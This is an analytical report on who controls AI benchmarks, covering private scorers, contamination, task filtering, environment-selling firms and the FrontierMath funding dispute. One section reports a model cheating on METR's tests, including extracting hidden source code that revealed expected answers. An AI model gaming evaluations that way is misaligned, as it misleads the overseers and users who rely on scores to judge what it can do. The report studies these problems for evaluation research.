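# Governance of private scoring oracles and task authorship in AI benchmarks

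## Benchmark tasks, scoring oracles and private tests

An AI benchmark is a set of tasks and a rule for scoring the answers, and people use it to compare AI systems. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers adjust their training in response to the scores, investors direct capital towards high scorers, and customers use the scores as a proxy for abilities they cannot check themselves.

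Organisers of machine learning competitions release training data, keep the test answers private and score the submissions. Challenges with withheld answers date back to at least June 1696, when Johann Bernoulli published a problem he had already solved (finding the shape of the curve down which a bead slides fastest) and invited other mathematicians to try it. Stolovitzky, Saez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *AI Competitions and Benchmarks*, call this perhaps the first challenge put to many people when only a few knew the answer.

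*Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, lists three parts of a scoring rule: the answer key, the method for deciding whether an output matches it, and the procedure for combining the separate results into one figure. Changing any of them can change a ranking.

### One coding task, from issue to leaderboard

To build SWE-bench, a widely used software engineering benchmark, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (*SWE-bench*, 2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code) from 12 open-source Python projects. They kept the accepted ones that resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests, then ran those tests before and after each change and required at least one to go from fail to pass. This left 2,294 tasks. The issue text comes from a user reporting a problem and the tests usually come from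 whoever fixed it, so neither was written for a benchmark. OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of these tasks and in 2024 published a curated set of 500 as SWE-bench Verified, according to its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

One of the 500 tasks is pylint-4551. Pylint checks Python code, and its pyreverse component draws diagrams of a program's structure. A user complains that pyreverse ignores type hints, the notes in code that state what kind of value a variable holds, and wants the diagrams to show them. The AI system receives the user's report and a copy of the project from before the repair, but not the tests.

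The harness is the software that sets the model's tools, memory, time and number of attempts. A model by itself only produces text, so the harness has to supply files and collect the finished change. The choice of harness can greatly affect the score. In 2023 experiments by Jimenez and colleagues, with the same tasks and scorer, Claude 2 solved 1.96% of the tasks when a keyword search chose the files it received, and 4.8% when it received only the files that the human repair had edited. *Autonomous Code Review* (2026) therefore treats a score as a measurement of the model together with its tools. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that publishes the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, may report a model's ARC-AGI-3 results under two harnesses, one neutral between developers and one with memory features designed by the model's developer. It labels each result.

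The scorer then applies the system's change to the project and runs the tests that the human repair turned from fail to pass, along with those that passed both before and after it. Another small program reads the test log to determine which tests passed. *UTBoost* (2025) describes these log readers as hand-written for each project, averaging 23 lines of code. A task counts as solved only if every test passes. The leaderboard ranks systems by the percentage of tasks solved, so pylint-4551 is worth 0.2 percentage points on a 500-task set.

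Many correct repairs of pylint-4551 score zero because the test file imports `get_annotation`, a function that the human author happened to create and the issue text never mentions. A system that repairs pyreverse but gives its function another name triggers an import error. According to *Relic* (2026), a benchmark may hide test instances but should not hide requirements. If the public specification requires JSON and CSV files, a hidden test can fairly use an unfamiliar JSON file, but a test that requires YAML adds a new requirement, as does the test that imports `get_annotation`.

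### Kinds of scorer

A scoring oracle is the program, model or person that takes an answer and returns its score. It is private when outsiders can see the score but not how the oracle produced it. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) describes the simplest version, in which an independent party keeps the test data on a server, participants send predictions, and the server returns a single number. The kind of oracle determines how much its operator can decide.

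**Exact match** compares the answer with a stored key. The operator decides little during scoring, but somebody has already chosen the key and decided whether "1/2" matches "0.5". Faulty keys can hide differences between models. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) cites a cleaned-up version of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B made equally many errors on the original, but Llama made eight times as many as Claude on the corrected version.

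**A proof checker** verifies that each step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean follows from the rules. Once the statement to prove is fixed, scoring involves almost no discretion. The earlier step of translating the problem into formal language does require judgment, and a mistake there can produce a statement that is trivially true or describes a different problem.

**Hidden unit tests** run the submitted code on chosen cases, and those cases determine what counts as correct. The tests can reject correct code, as with pylint-4551, or accept incorrect code. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) gives an example of the latter from seaborn, a plotting library, where the issue concerns missing values in either of two inputs but the test covers only the case where both have them. Citing earlier work, it reports that on 5.3% of SWE-bench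 Verified tasks, systems can pass without resolving the issue.

**Human votes** determine the ranking on Chatbot Arena (now Arena), where visitors compare answers from two models and pick the better one. The operator decides which models enter, how often each appears, which votes to throw out as spam, and whether developers may test unreleased models in private. On benchmarks that use expert graders instead, the operator also picks and instructs the graders.

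**A model as judge** reads each answer and grades it against written instructions. The operator chooses the judge model, its version and the instructions, and can change any of them. This method probably gives the operator more discretion than any other automatic method, because an outsider cannot recompute a grade without the same model and instructions. Cruz and Aji accept such judges for diagnosis but not as the sole authority.

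### Contamination and holdout sets

Contamination is the presence of test tasks or answers in a system's training data, which inflates its score. It can happen without bad intent, because developers train on text and code from the public web, and the SWE-bench repairs are in public repositories.

To check for prior exposure to SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three other models (GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview) about every task, over 15 turns and with varied prompts. All three reproduced the original fix or exact wording from the problem statement for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's ID. These results show that the models had been exposed to some of the tasks, but not how many points each model gained from that exposure.

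Newly written tests give a better idea of how inflated benchmark scores are. Cruz and Aji report that models in the Phi and Mistral families were up to 13% less accurate on GSM1k, a new set of problems built to mirror GSM8K, than on GSM8K itself.

Contamination can also help a model pass faulty tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description does not explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning contained details from the project's later release notes. On a task like that, a system with the right training data may outscore a more capable system without it.

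Publishers respond with holdout sets, which are tasks kept from developers so that their systems cannot be trained on them. SWE-bench's tests are less protected, since the model cannot see them during a run but anyone can download them. ARC Prize publishes some tasks openly, keeps a "semi-private" set for testing commercial models, and restricts a fully private set to a few trusted parties. The semi-private set exists because testing a model that runs on its developer's computers requires sending the questions there. ARC Prize requires the developer to agree to retain nothing, but acknowledges that some leakage over time is still possible. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) says that leakage remains possible under contracts and no-logging promises in general, and proposes running the model and test together inside encrypted hardware.

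### What a private test hides from everyone else

Hiding a test from developers also hides it from anyone who might check it for faults. The `get_annotation` fault was found because people could read the tests. OpenAI took 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs, and had at least six engineers review each one. They found material faults in 59.4% of them. That is about 82 tasks, or at least 16% of the whole set, since the review did not cover the other 362. The best reported score at the time was 80.9%. That score alone does not show whether the missing 19 points came from the models or from the scorer, and on OpenAI's count most of them could have come from the scorer.

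SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as the replacement, fared little better. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents under human supervision reviewed the benchmark's 731 public tasks and found 200 broken, while a separate group of engineers found 249. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. The gap between the two counts suggests that deciding whether a task is broken takes judgement, which is a reason to use more than one reviewer.

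With a private test, outsiders can do none of this unless the publisher gives them access. Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025) object in *Benchmarking is Broken* that the curator alone then controls access, task updates and scoring. Outsiders cannot tell an honest mistake in the scorer from a deliberate bias towards a favoured developer. In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) would keep live questions secret but open the procedures around them.

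### Who does what

Five roles matter here. The task author writes or selects the tasks. The publisher issues the benchmark, runs or supervises the scoring, and publishes the results. The sponsor pays for the benchmark or its prizes. The developer trains the systems under test. The auditor is someone other than the publisher who checks the tasks or scoring.

It is possible to keep these apart by design. In the model of *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026), the sponsor fixes all rules and the budget before the first entry and does nothing afterwards, while verifiers run the scorer and decide which entries to accept. Existing benchmarks are usually less tidy:

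- Jimenez and colleagues selected the SWE-bench tasks, published the benchmark and trained their own model for it. They took its 19,000 training examples from 37 other projects to avoid contamination.
- OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, develops models that compete on it, and later reviewed it. OpenAI calls that review an audit, but in the sense used here only its check of SWE-Bench Pro was one, and there the auditor was a developer with models on the leaderboard.
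- PeerBench, the community-run platform that Wohnig and colleagues propose, spreads task-writing over many contributors, yet each contributor also supplies the scoring function, queries the models and computes the scores. Reviewers check the work.
- ARC Prize accepts donations from AI companies whose models it tests. It discloses them and states that donors get no privileged access to hidden tasks. An academic panel reviews its methods, though not each result.

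A benchmark's sponsor can also be an AI developer, as when OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark from the research institute Epoch AI. Such overlap does not prove misconduct. OpenAI had the models, engineers and money to find faults in SWE-bench Verified, and it published findings that discredited its own benchmark. Readers could check those findings, however, because the tasks were public.

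### How a score becomes a training signal

One route is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, a scorer marks each attempt, and the training program adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The mark is the reward, so the model learns to satisfy any quirk in the scorer. A developer can do this without the private test if it can build imitations. *SWE-Factory* (2025) presents an open-source pipeline that turns GitHub issues into tasks for both training and benchmarks; in one trial it produced 269 valid tasks from 671 issues at an average of $0.045 each. The trial shows that imitations are cheap to build, but it does not measure how many any particular developer builds.

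The other route is selection, in which a developer trains several versions of a model, has each one scored and keeps the best. This requires only the scores, so it works even when the oracle is fully private. Cruz and Aji cite evidence that developers tested up to 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena before releasing one. Even if such variants were all equally good, the top score would overstate their ability. If 27 versions each had an independent 80% chance of solving each task in a 500-task test, their scores would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 1.8 percentage points, and the best score would on average be about 83.6%.

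### Four safeguards

A versioned challenge class is a named specification of tasks, scorer, harness, resource limits and access rules. Scores are comparable only within the same version. An audit lets a party other than the publisher inspect the hidden tasks or the scorer. A bond is a deposit that the publisher partly or fully forfeits if someone proves a stated breach. Competition among publishers lets developers and readers use another publisher's benchmark when they doubt a score.

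## How control over tasks and scoring steers what AI systems are trained to do

When developers train towards a score, whoever sets the score determines part of what they train for. A party that controls both the tasks and the scorer decides which skills are worth training, and it can favor some developers over others in the comparison without altering anyone's answers.

### Choosing the tasks

Suppose a developer has 10 units of effort to divide between coding and writing. The level of each skill is the square root of the effort spent on it, so four times the effort only doubles the skill. The benchmark has 80 coding tasks and 20 writing tasks, so it weights the skills 0.8 and 0.2, but users need both equally.

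The developer splits 10 units of effort between coding (c) and writing (w) to maximize the score, 0.8√c + 0.2√w. At the best split, a little more effort on either skill raises the score by the same amount, so 0.8/√c = 0.2/√w. That makes √c four times √w, and c sixteen times w, so about 9.4 units go to coding and 0.6 to writing.

This split scores 2.61 on the benchmark and gives users a value of 1.92 (0.5√c + 0.5√w). An even split would give 2.24 on both measures. By following the benchmark, the developer raises its score by 17% and gives users about 14% less value.

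On these assumptions, a publisher who leaves out a skill causes a much larger loss than one who gets the weights slightly wrong. The loss is only 2% with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, but 29% if the benchmark leaves out writing altogether.

Knowing the scoring weights early also gives a developer an advantage. If one developer knows them and a rival trains evenly across tasks, the informed developer will lead the leaderboard by 17%, although users would get 17% more value from the rival's system. A contamination check would not detect this because no test question has leaked.

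Real benchmarks often have weights that nobody chose deliberately. In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) cite an analysis of 20 question-answering datasets, several of which had too many questions about men and Western places. They also cite a review of 445 language model benchmarks, more than half of which had either a contested definition of what they measured or no definition. They argue that benchmarks shape which systems developers build, and that the rewards go mostly to well-funded labs. The two reviews show skewed tests, but they do not measure how much any developer changed its training in response. The 14% in the example rests on the assumption that the developer cares only about the score.

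### Keeping only the tasks that chosen models fail

A publisher can also run existing models on candidate tasks and keep only the tasks they fail. This quickly produces a hard test, which is useful when leading models score above 90% on older tests, but it is unfair to the models used as the filter.

Suppose two equally able models, A and B, each solve 500 of 1,000 candidate tasks. Both solve the same 400, each solves another 100 that the other fails, and neither solves the remaining 400. If the publisher keeps only the 500 tasks that A failed, A scores 0% and B scores 20%.

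Wohnig and colleagues make this criticism of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 expert-written questions organised by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. They say the organisers chose five models and kept only questions that all five failed, which penalised those five and gave any new model an artificial advantage.

The benchmark's own paper, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), largely confirms the method. It describes testing each question on several leading models before accepting it for review. A question passed if the models could not solve it or, for multiple choice, if they did worse on average than random guessing. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts and sent about 13,000 questions to human reviewers. Phan and colleagues call the resulting low scores "partially by design" and warn that small changes in scores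 near zero are weak evidence of progress.

"All five fail" is a little too strong, however. Under the multiple-choice rule, which covers 24% of the questions, a question could survive even if one of the models answered it correctly. Models are also inconsistent, so one may later solve a question it failed during filtering. Filtering therefore lowers the filter models' scores but does not force them to zero.

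The size of the filter's effect is harder to establish. The scores in the paper range from 2.7% for GPT-4o to 13.4% for o3-mini (on text-only questions), and differences in ability could explain much of that range. A publisher can measure the effect by keeping some unfiltered tasks. *TruthfulQA* (2021), which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, has 437 questions filtered against GPT-3 and 380 unfiltered ones, and reports results for each group separately. If GPT-3 ranks lower on the filtered questions than on the others, the filter is a likely reason. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a medical safety benchmark in Japanese, compares 15 models from the five families used in its filter with three general-purpose models from other families. This is a weaker check because the two groups of models may differ for other reasons.

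The unfairness fades as the models used to filter the tasks go out of use. A comparison between two newer models is mostly fair, unless one is derived from a filter model and makes the same mistakes. But a publisher that refilters its tasks every year chooses each time which models to penalise, and a publisher that also develops models could leave its own models out of the filter.

Filtering also concentrates wrong answer keys, because even a very capable model will "fail" a question whose key is wrong. Suppose 3% of the 70,000 attempts had involved a wrong key and the models had failed them all. Those 2,100 would have made up 16% of the 13,000 questions sent to reviewers, who would then have had to catch them. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 physics questions from the exam, 16 of which had an incorrect or unphysical reference answer. Nobody appears to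 have published a matching review of the rejected questions, so the filter may not be the cause, though one would expect it to produce errors at that rate.

### Deciding what counts as success

METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates a model's "50% time horizon". This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested on the same harness. On one task the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

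| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours (95% interval: 5 to 40) |
| Discard | 71 hours (95% interval: 13 to 11,400) |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours |

A figure of 11.3 hours puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. A figure of 270 hours would put it far ahead of both. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust.

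The figures differ so much because a few long tasks determine where the success rate falls to 50%. A model might solve four of ten long tasks honestly, cheat on three and fail three. Its success rate would be 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if those runs are discarded and 70% if cheating counts as success. Only the first figure is below 50%, so the way cheating is scored determines whether the model's horizon reaches tasks of that length.

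Counting cheating as failure makes sense for someone who wants to know what work the model will do as instructed. METR also has to decide which behaviour is cheating, and it notes that its prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats.

METR kept to its standard rule and published the alternatives, so readers can see how much depends on the choice. A publisher with a private scorer could publish whichever figure it liked, and outsiders would not know about the others. However, METR's agreement with OpenAI required OpenAI's communications and legal staff to review and approve the post. METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information.

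For a newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people who build or use training environments. The interviewees consistently named resistance to cheating as the most important measure of an environment's quality.

### A model of a well-meaning evaluator

*Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses whether an evaluator could choose its tasks so that a developer chasing the score does best by making real improvements. It models this as a game between one evaluator and one developer. Each possible task f has a social weight μ(f), roughly how often people encounter it. The evaluator wants to maximise a model's weighted performance across all tasks but knows only some of them. The developer may know others and cares only about its published score. The evaluator first announces its scoring rule and how it will pick tasks. The developer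 then chooses a model, and the evaluator draws the tasks and publishes the score.

The first result is that no scoring rule can guarantee the best outcome for society if the evaluator announces a fixed list that leaves out some tasks. In the effort example, the developer knows the benchmark has no writing tasks, so it puts all 10 units of effort into coding, and users lose 29%.

The main result concerns an evaluator that keeps its list private and draws one task from it at random. The developer then does best by training for the mix of tasks that it expects. Truong and colleagues prove that society's loss is at most

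4B × TV(μ, π),

where π is the developer's belief about which tasks may appear and TV is the total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. B is the most that a change of model can alter the score on any single task. When the developer's expectations match society's needs, the loss is zero.

In the two-skill example, a developer that thinks coding and writing are equally likely will split its effort evenly, and users lose nothing. If it expects weights of 0.8 and 0.2, it will return to the split of 9.4 and 0.6 without seeing the test. The distance between those beliefs and users' needs is 0.3, and B is √10 (about 3.16), so the bound is about 3.8. The actual loss is 0.32, and the bound exceeds even the best possible value to users, 2.24. The bound is too loose to predict the loss in this case, but it shows that the loss must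 shrink to zero as the developer's beliefs approach users' needs.

The argument relies on the developer not knowing which tasks the evaluator has thought of. A task the evaluator has never thought of cannot appear in the draw. The developer prepares for such a task only because it wrongly believes the task might appear.

Repeated testing corrects that belief. If the evaluator reveals k tasks in each of t rounds and there are N possible tasks, the bound on the loss becomes 4B × kt/(kt + N), assuming the developer's initial beliefs were accurate. With 400 possible tasks and four revealed per round, the bound is 9% of 4B after 10 rounds and 50% after 100.

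Revealing fewer tasks slows this down but makes scores noisier. A model that solves half of all tasks will score either 0% or 100% on a single one. Averaging over 100 tasks cuts the standard deviation from 50 percentage points to about 5. Truong and colleagues derive a formula for the best number of tasks to reveal. For 400 possible pass-or-fail tasks, a model that solves half of them and an evaluator that corrects a tenth of its task mix per round, the formula gives three or four tasks. The scores would then have a standard deviation of more than 20 points, which is too noisy to rank models on a leaderboard. The number is so low because the formula gives equal weight to a unit of score variance and a unit of loss from specialisation. A publisher that needs stable rankings would have to give variance more weight.

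As a longer-term remedy, they propose that the evaluator keep finding and filling gaps in the benchmark, for instance by using reports from users whose models failed at something it did not test. In their simulation, the loss rises at first and then falls if the evaluator does this; otherwise it keeps rising. Results are worst when the evaluator reveals many tasks and updates slowly, which they say many benchmarks do by default.

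Truong and colleagues acknowledge that developers' beliefs are hard to measure and that private tests reduce public accountability. Adding new tasks can also be slow. They report that HELM, a widely used collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 tasks in five years.

For questions of control, the most important assumption is that the evaluator is benevolent, meaning that it has no stake in any developer and no developer can pay to influence the benchmark's design. Without that assumption, secrecy can have the opposite effect to the one the model predicts. Private weights keep developers training broadly when the evaluator is honest, but a dishonest evaluator can pass them to a favoured developer, giving it a 17% lead in the effort example.

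### Firms that sell training environments and publish benchmarks

A reinforcement learning environment consists of tasks, a grader, and a setting in which a model can act, such as a simulated office with email and spreadsheets. A benchmark has much the same parts, so a company whose experts can write one can also write the other. Training seems to be the larger business. An employee of one environment company told Barber and Denain that requests for training outnumbered those for benchmarking by perhaps 10 or 20 to 1. Interviewees mostly put prices at $200 to $2,000 per task.

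**Surge AI** uses CoreCraft, a simulated computer retailer, both to train agents and to rank models. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) introduces it as a training environment with 23 tools and more than 2,500 customers, orders and other records. All 15 models that Surge tested for its CoreCraft leaderboard scored below 35%. Surge also trained an open model, GLM 4.6, on 1,000 CoreCraft tasks, and its score on 150 held-out tasks rose from 25.4% to 36.8%. Surge says that these held-out tasks are separate from the leaderboard's tasks.

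That separation prevents a model from memorising the leaderboard's questions, but a developer that buys CoreCraft training can still train its model on the same tools, company policies and style of grading. Some of the improvement was evidently general, since the trained model's score also rose from 18.8% to 25.6% on Toolathlon, a benchmark covering 32 other applications. That is a relative gain of 36%, compared with 45% in CoreCraft.

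A company that sells training material may have helped build the "external" benchmarks it uses to show that the material works. In June 2026 Surge AI published ComplexConstraints, an instruction-following benchmark. Later that month Surge reported that training a small model on 1,000 of the benchmark's grading rubrics had improved the model's results on two external benchmarks. Surge had built one of them, AdvancedIF, with Meta. Surge also publishes GDP.pdf, a test of work with professional documents. It says that OpenAI and Anthropic have both cited GDP.pdf results when releasing models, and it has since reported training another developer's model on GDP.pdf. This does not show that OpenAI or Anthropic trained on the material, but a reader comparing their scores would still want to know which developers had bought it.

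Scale AI sells environments for both training and evaluation. It says that nearly half of its new training-data projects involve them, and that models trained in them improved on "the corresponding public benchmarks". Besides co-organising Humanity's Last Exam, it runs the SEAL leaderboards, which Wohnig and colleagues list as having private test sets and in-house quality control. *Private Benchmarks for Fairer Tests* reports that SEAL ranked models from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI at launch, and that developers wanting to be ranked could contact Scale. Scale AI's job advertisement *Staff Software Engineer, RL Environments* describes a single unit, Scale Frontier Data, as the source of both training and evaluation data for leading labs.

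Mercor builds environments and benchmarks in similar ways. Its *Frontier data for frontier AI* describes building an environment by creating a realistic world full of data, adding tools, and writing tasks and verifiers. For the APEX-Agents benchmark, according to Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents*, industry professionals spent five to ten days creating such a world and then wrote tasks from its files. *APEX-Agents* (2026) reports that Mercor released all 480 tasks with their rubrics and model answers. This makes the benchmark easier to check than a private one, but developers can now train on the tasks too. Mercor withheld the evaluation cases for an earlier benchmark, described in *The AI Productivity Index* (2025).

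The two businesses differ mainly in their customers and terms. Developers pay for environments, and two founders told Barber and Denain that exclusive access costs four or five times as much. The benchmark results are public and bring the firm attention. The safeguards these firms describe mostly concern the tasks, such as Surge's separate sets. Neither Surge's CoreCraft page nor Scale's page on its environments includes a rule about people, such as one keeping a benchmark's authors off training projects for developers they will rank, though such rules may exist internally.

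A firm that sells training data has a fairly clear commercial incentive to publish a leaderboard on which every model does badly, because low scores suggest a need for that data. This incentive is not evidence that Surge, Scale or Mercor has rigged a ranking, and low scores may simply be accurate.

### The case for giving one party control

One argument for giving one party control of both the task and the scorer is that it keeps them consistent. Different people wrote the issue and the tests for pylint-4551, whereas a single author of both can check that the tests require only what the task specifies. Single control does not prevent other mistakes, however. Contributors to Humanity's Last Exam wrote both the question and the answer, with a detailed explanation, and reviewers still found 16 faulty answers among 99.

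A single controller can also act faster. METR could see that cheating was distorting its estimate and recalculate it without first getting several organisations to agree on a new rule. In Truong and colleagues' model, an evaluator that corrects its gaps faster can safely reveal more tasks. But HELM's pace suggests that central control does not guarantee speed, and that adding tasks can be the bottleneck.

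Reputation is probably the best argument for trusting publishers to score honestly. A publisher has little to offer once readers stop trusting it, and METR protected its credibility by publishing figures that made its own measurement look unreliable. But reputation only deters misconduct that someone might discover. If favouring a customer is worth $1 million and there is a 50% chance of exposure, a publisher that cares only about money needs more than $2 million of future business at stake to stay honest. If keeping the scorer private cuts that chance to 5%, the publisher needs more than $20 million at stake. A firm that also sells training data has to protect its reputation with developers too, and a developer may value a high score more than a fair one.

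## Finding out who controls a benchmark

A leaderboard usually carries one organisation's name, even when others paid for the tasks, own them or can read them. The simplest way to find those other parties is to ask the same eight questions about every benchmark and write down a name in answer to each.

| Question | What that party can do |
|---|---|
| Who paid? | Set the budget and attach terms to it |
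| Who wrote the tasks? | Decide which skills earn points |
| Who owns them? | License, withhold or publish them |
| Who can read the tasks and answers? | Train on them, or use them to compare trial versions of a model |
| Who wrote the scorer? | Decide what counts as correct |
| Who runs it? | Choose the harness, the number of attempts and which runs count |
| Who may publish results? | Hold back an unwelcome score |
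| Who can change or retire the test? | Alter a ranking later, or end it |

The publisher's own pages are the place to start, especially the funding statement, the acknowledgements and the list of past changes. Comparing these pages with older versions can show whether a sponsor was added later. Contributors can say what the publisher told them when they signed up. An outsider has to ask the publisher for anything still missing.

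Each answer needs a date and a note of the evidence for it, since a signed contract is better evidence than a remark in an interview. "Unknown" is an acceptable answer and does not mean "nobody". It also helps to find out who has influence over each named party, such as a parent company or a large shareholder.

The main thing to look for in a finished map is a developer whose models the benchmark ranks. That developer's access to the tasks and answers usually matters more than its funding, because having them gives it an advantage even if it paid nothing. If it funded the test without seeing it, it has little to train on.

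### FrontierMath from November 2024 to January 2025

The investor Nat Friedman funded a pilot of FrontierMath. Epoch AI then approached several possible funders for the full benchmark and reached an agreement with OpenAI, which supplied money and technical expertise.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes the terms that govern the benchmark. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. Epoch may test any company's models on them and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share questions or answers with anyone else. It also needed OpenAI's permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement publicly.

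- On 7 November 2024 Epoch announced the benchmark without mentioning OpenAI. It had asked for permission beforehand and did not yet have it.
- On 20 December OpenAI announced its o3 model with a FrontierMath score of about 25%, when earlier models had scored around 2% or less. Epoch had by then received permission, and it updated its paper that day to thank OpenAI for its support. It did not explain that OpenAI owned the problems and could read them.
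- In January 2025 an Epoch contractor complained in an online post that the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised.
- On 23 January Epoch published its account of the terms.

The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* summarises the complaint. More than 60 mathematicians had worked on the problems under confidentiality agreements, and most believed that only Epoch would use their work. According to the post, they remained unaware of OpenAI's role even after the o3 announcement. Epoch wrote that "many" did not know, and Besiroglu said that Epoch had told some of them that an AI lab was paying, but not which one. The omission mattered because a mathematician willing to write problems for a research institute that measures AI might refuse to write them for a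 company that builds it, or might charge that company more.

*'Manipulative and disgraceful': OpenAI's critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025) reports that Besiroglu said OpenAI's contract had kept Epoch from disclosing the funding earlier. Epoch later added that the contract had allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. Both statements can be true, since OpenAI's terms kept its name out of public view. Epoch has acknowledged that it failed to tell contributors what the contract allowed.

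The account of the holdout set also changed. Besiroglu described a set that OpenAI had not seen and that let Epoch verify scores independently. But on 23 January Epoch said it was still finalising this set of 50 problems, and that OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. So Epoch could not have used the finished set to check o3's 25% score when OpenAI announced it. A developer that has the questions can also still pay mathematicians to solve them, or train on similar problems.

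A holdout set of 50 problems can also reveal only a large distortion. Suppose a model scores 25% on the 250 problems whose answers its developer has, but would have scored 15% without that access. On the holdout it should score about 15%, with a standard error of 5 points. The 10-point gap between the two scores is about 1.7 times its standard error, below the usual threshold of two.

According to Besiroglu, OpenAI promised verbally not to train on the problems. Epoch's statement of 23 January does not mention this promise. As he described it, the promise covered only training, so OpenAI could have kept it and still scored trial versions of a model on FrontierMath to choose the best one. Rivals did not have the problems, so they could not have done this without Epoch's help.

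OpenAI had not answered Fortune's question about training when Meyer's article appeared on 21 January. Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, wrote on social media that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all. If that is accurate, it rules out selection as well as training, but only for those two models, and outsiders cannot check it. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, accused OpenAI of staging the o3 presentation to make itself look closer to human-level AI than it was. He also asked how far it had trained "directly or indirectly" on the material, though his quoted remarks contain no evidence that it had.

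Later accounts sometimes merge these events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, states that OpenAI's funding and its access to the problems both became public on the day of the o3 announcement. According to Epoch, only OpenAI's support became public that day. About a month later, readers learned who owned the problems and who could read them, which matters more for judging the score than OpenAI's support does.

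### The completed map, and how the terms changed

Tier 4 is a later set of 50 research-level problems that OpenAI also commissioned. The map for both sets looks like this:

| Question | First 300 problems (January 2025) | Tier 4 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who paid? | OpenAI; Nat Friedman for the pilot | OpenAI |
| Who wrote the tasks? | Mathematicians working for Epoch | Mathematicians working for Epoch |
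| Who owns them? | OpenAI | Probably OpenAI |
| Who can read the tasks and answers? | Epoch; OpenAI for 250, plus the other 50 questions without answers | Epoch; OpenAI for 28 of the 48 private problems |
| Who wrote the scorer? | Epoch | Epoch |
| Who runs it? | Epoch; OpenAI for its own o3 score | Epoch |
| Who may publish results? | Epoch for any model; OpenAI for its own | Epoch |
| Who can change or retire the test? | Epoch edits it; OpenAI's rights as owner are unclear | Epoch edits it; OpenAI's rights are unclear |

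OpenAI appears in five, possibly six, rows of the first column. An owner can normally publish what it owns, and publishing the problems would end their use as a private test. In its account of the contract, Epoch does not say whether OpenAI may publish them.

According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch took no part in OpenAI's o3 runs, and its own results differ from OpenAI's. Epoch gives three possible reasons: OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness or more computing power per problem, or the difference may come from the problems themselves (180 in OpenAI's runs, 290 in Epoch's).

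The Tier 4 terms are stricter about access. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI has 28 of the 48 private problems with their solutions, and that Epoch withholds both the questions and solutions for the other 20. The table lists the owner as "Probably OpenAI", which is inferred from OpenAI having commissioned the work and Epoch's statement that clients typically own work they commission.

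This split allows a rough test of whether access helped. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight Tier 4 problems at least once over two runs, five of them in the holdout. It therefore solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could not see and 11% of those it could, the reverse of what one would expect if OpenAI had trained on its share. But the numbers are small: if access made no difference and the two groups were equally hard, five or more of the eight would fall in the holdout about 18% of the time. The holdout problems may also be easier.

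In June 2026, after finding errors in 42% of the problems, Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath with 338 problems, 43 of them in Tier 4. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* discloses that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has "exclusive access to a subset", but does not give the subset's size. Epoch removed seven Tier 4 problems, which leaves 41 private ones. If all seven came from the private set and the access terms stayed the same, the earlier figures imply that OpenAI has access to between 21 and 28 of the 41, or 51% to 68%.

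How much a reader learns depends on which page they open. Epoch AI's project page, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, has one line saying that OpenAI supports the project. "Supports" could describe a donation with no conditions, and a reader who stops there will not learn that OpenAI, whose models the benchmark ranks, can read part of the test.

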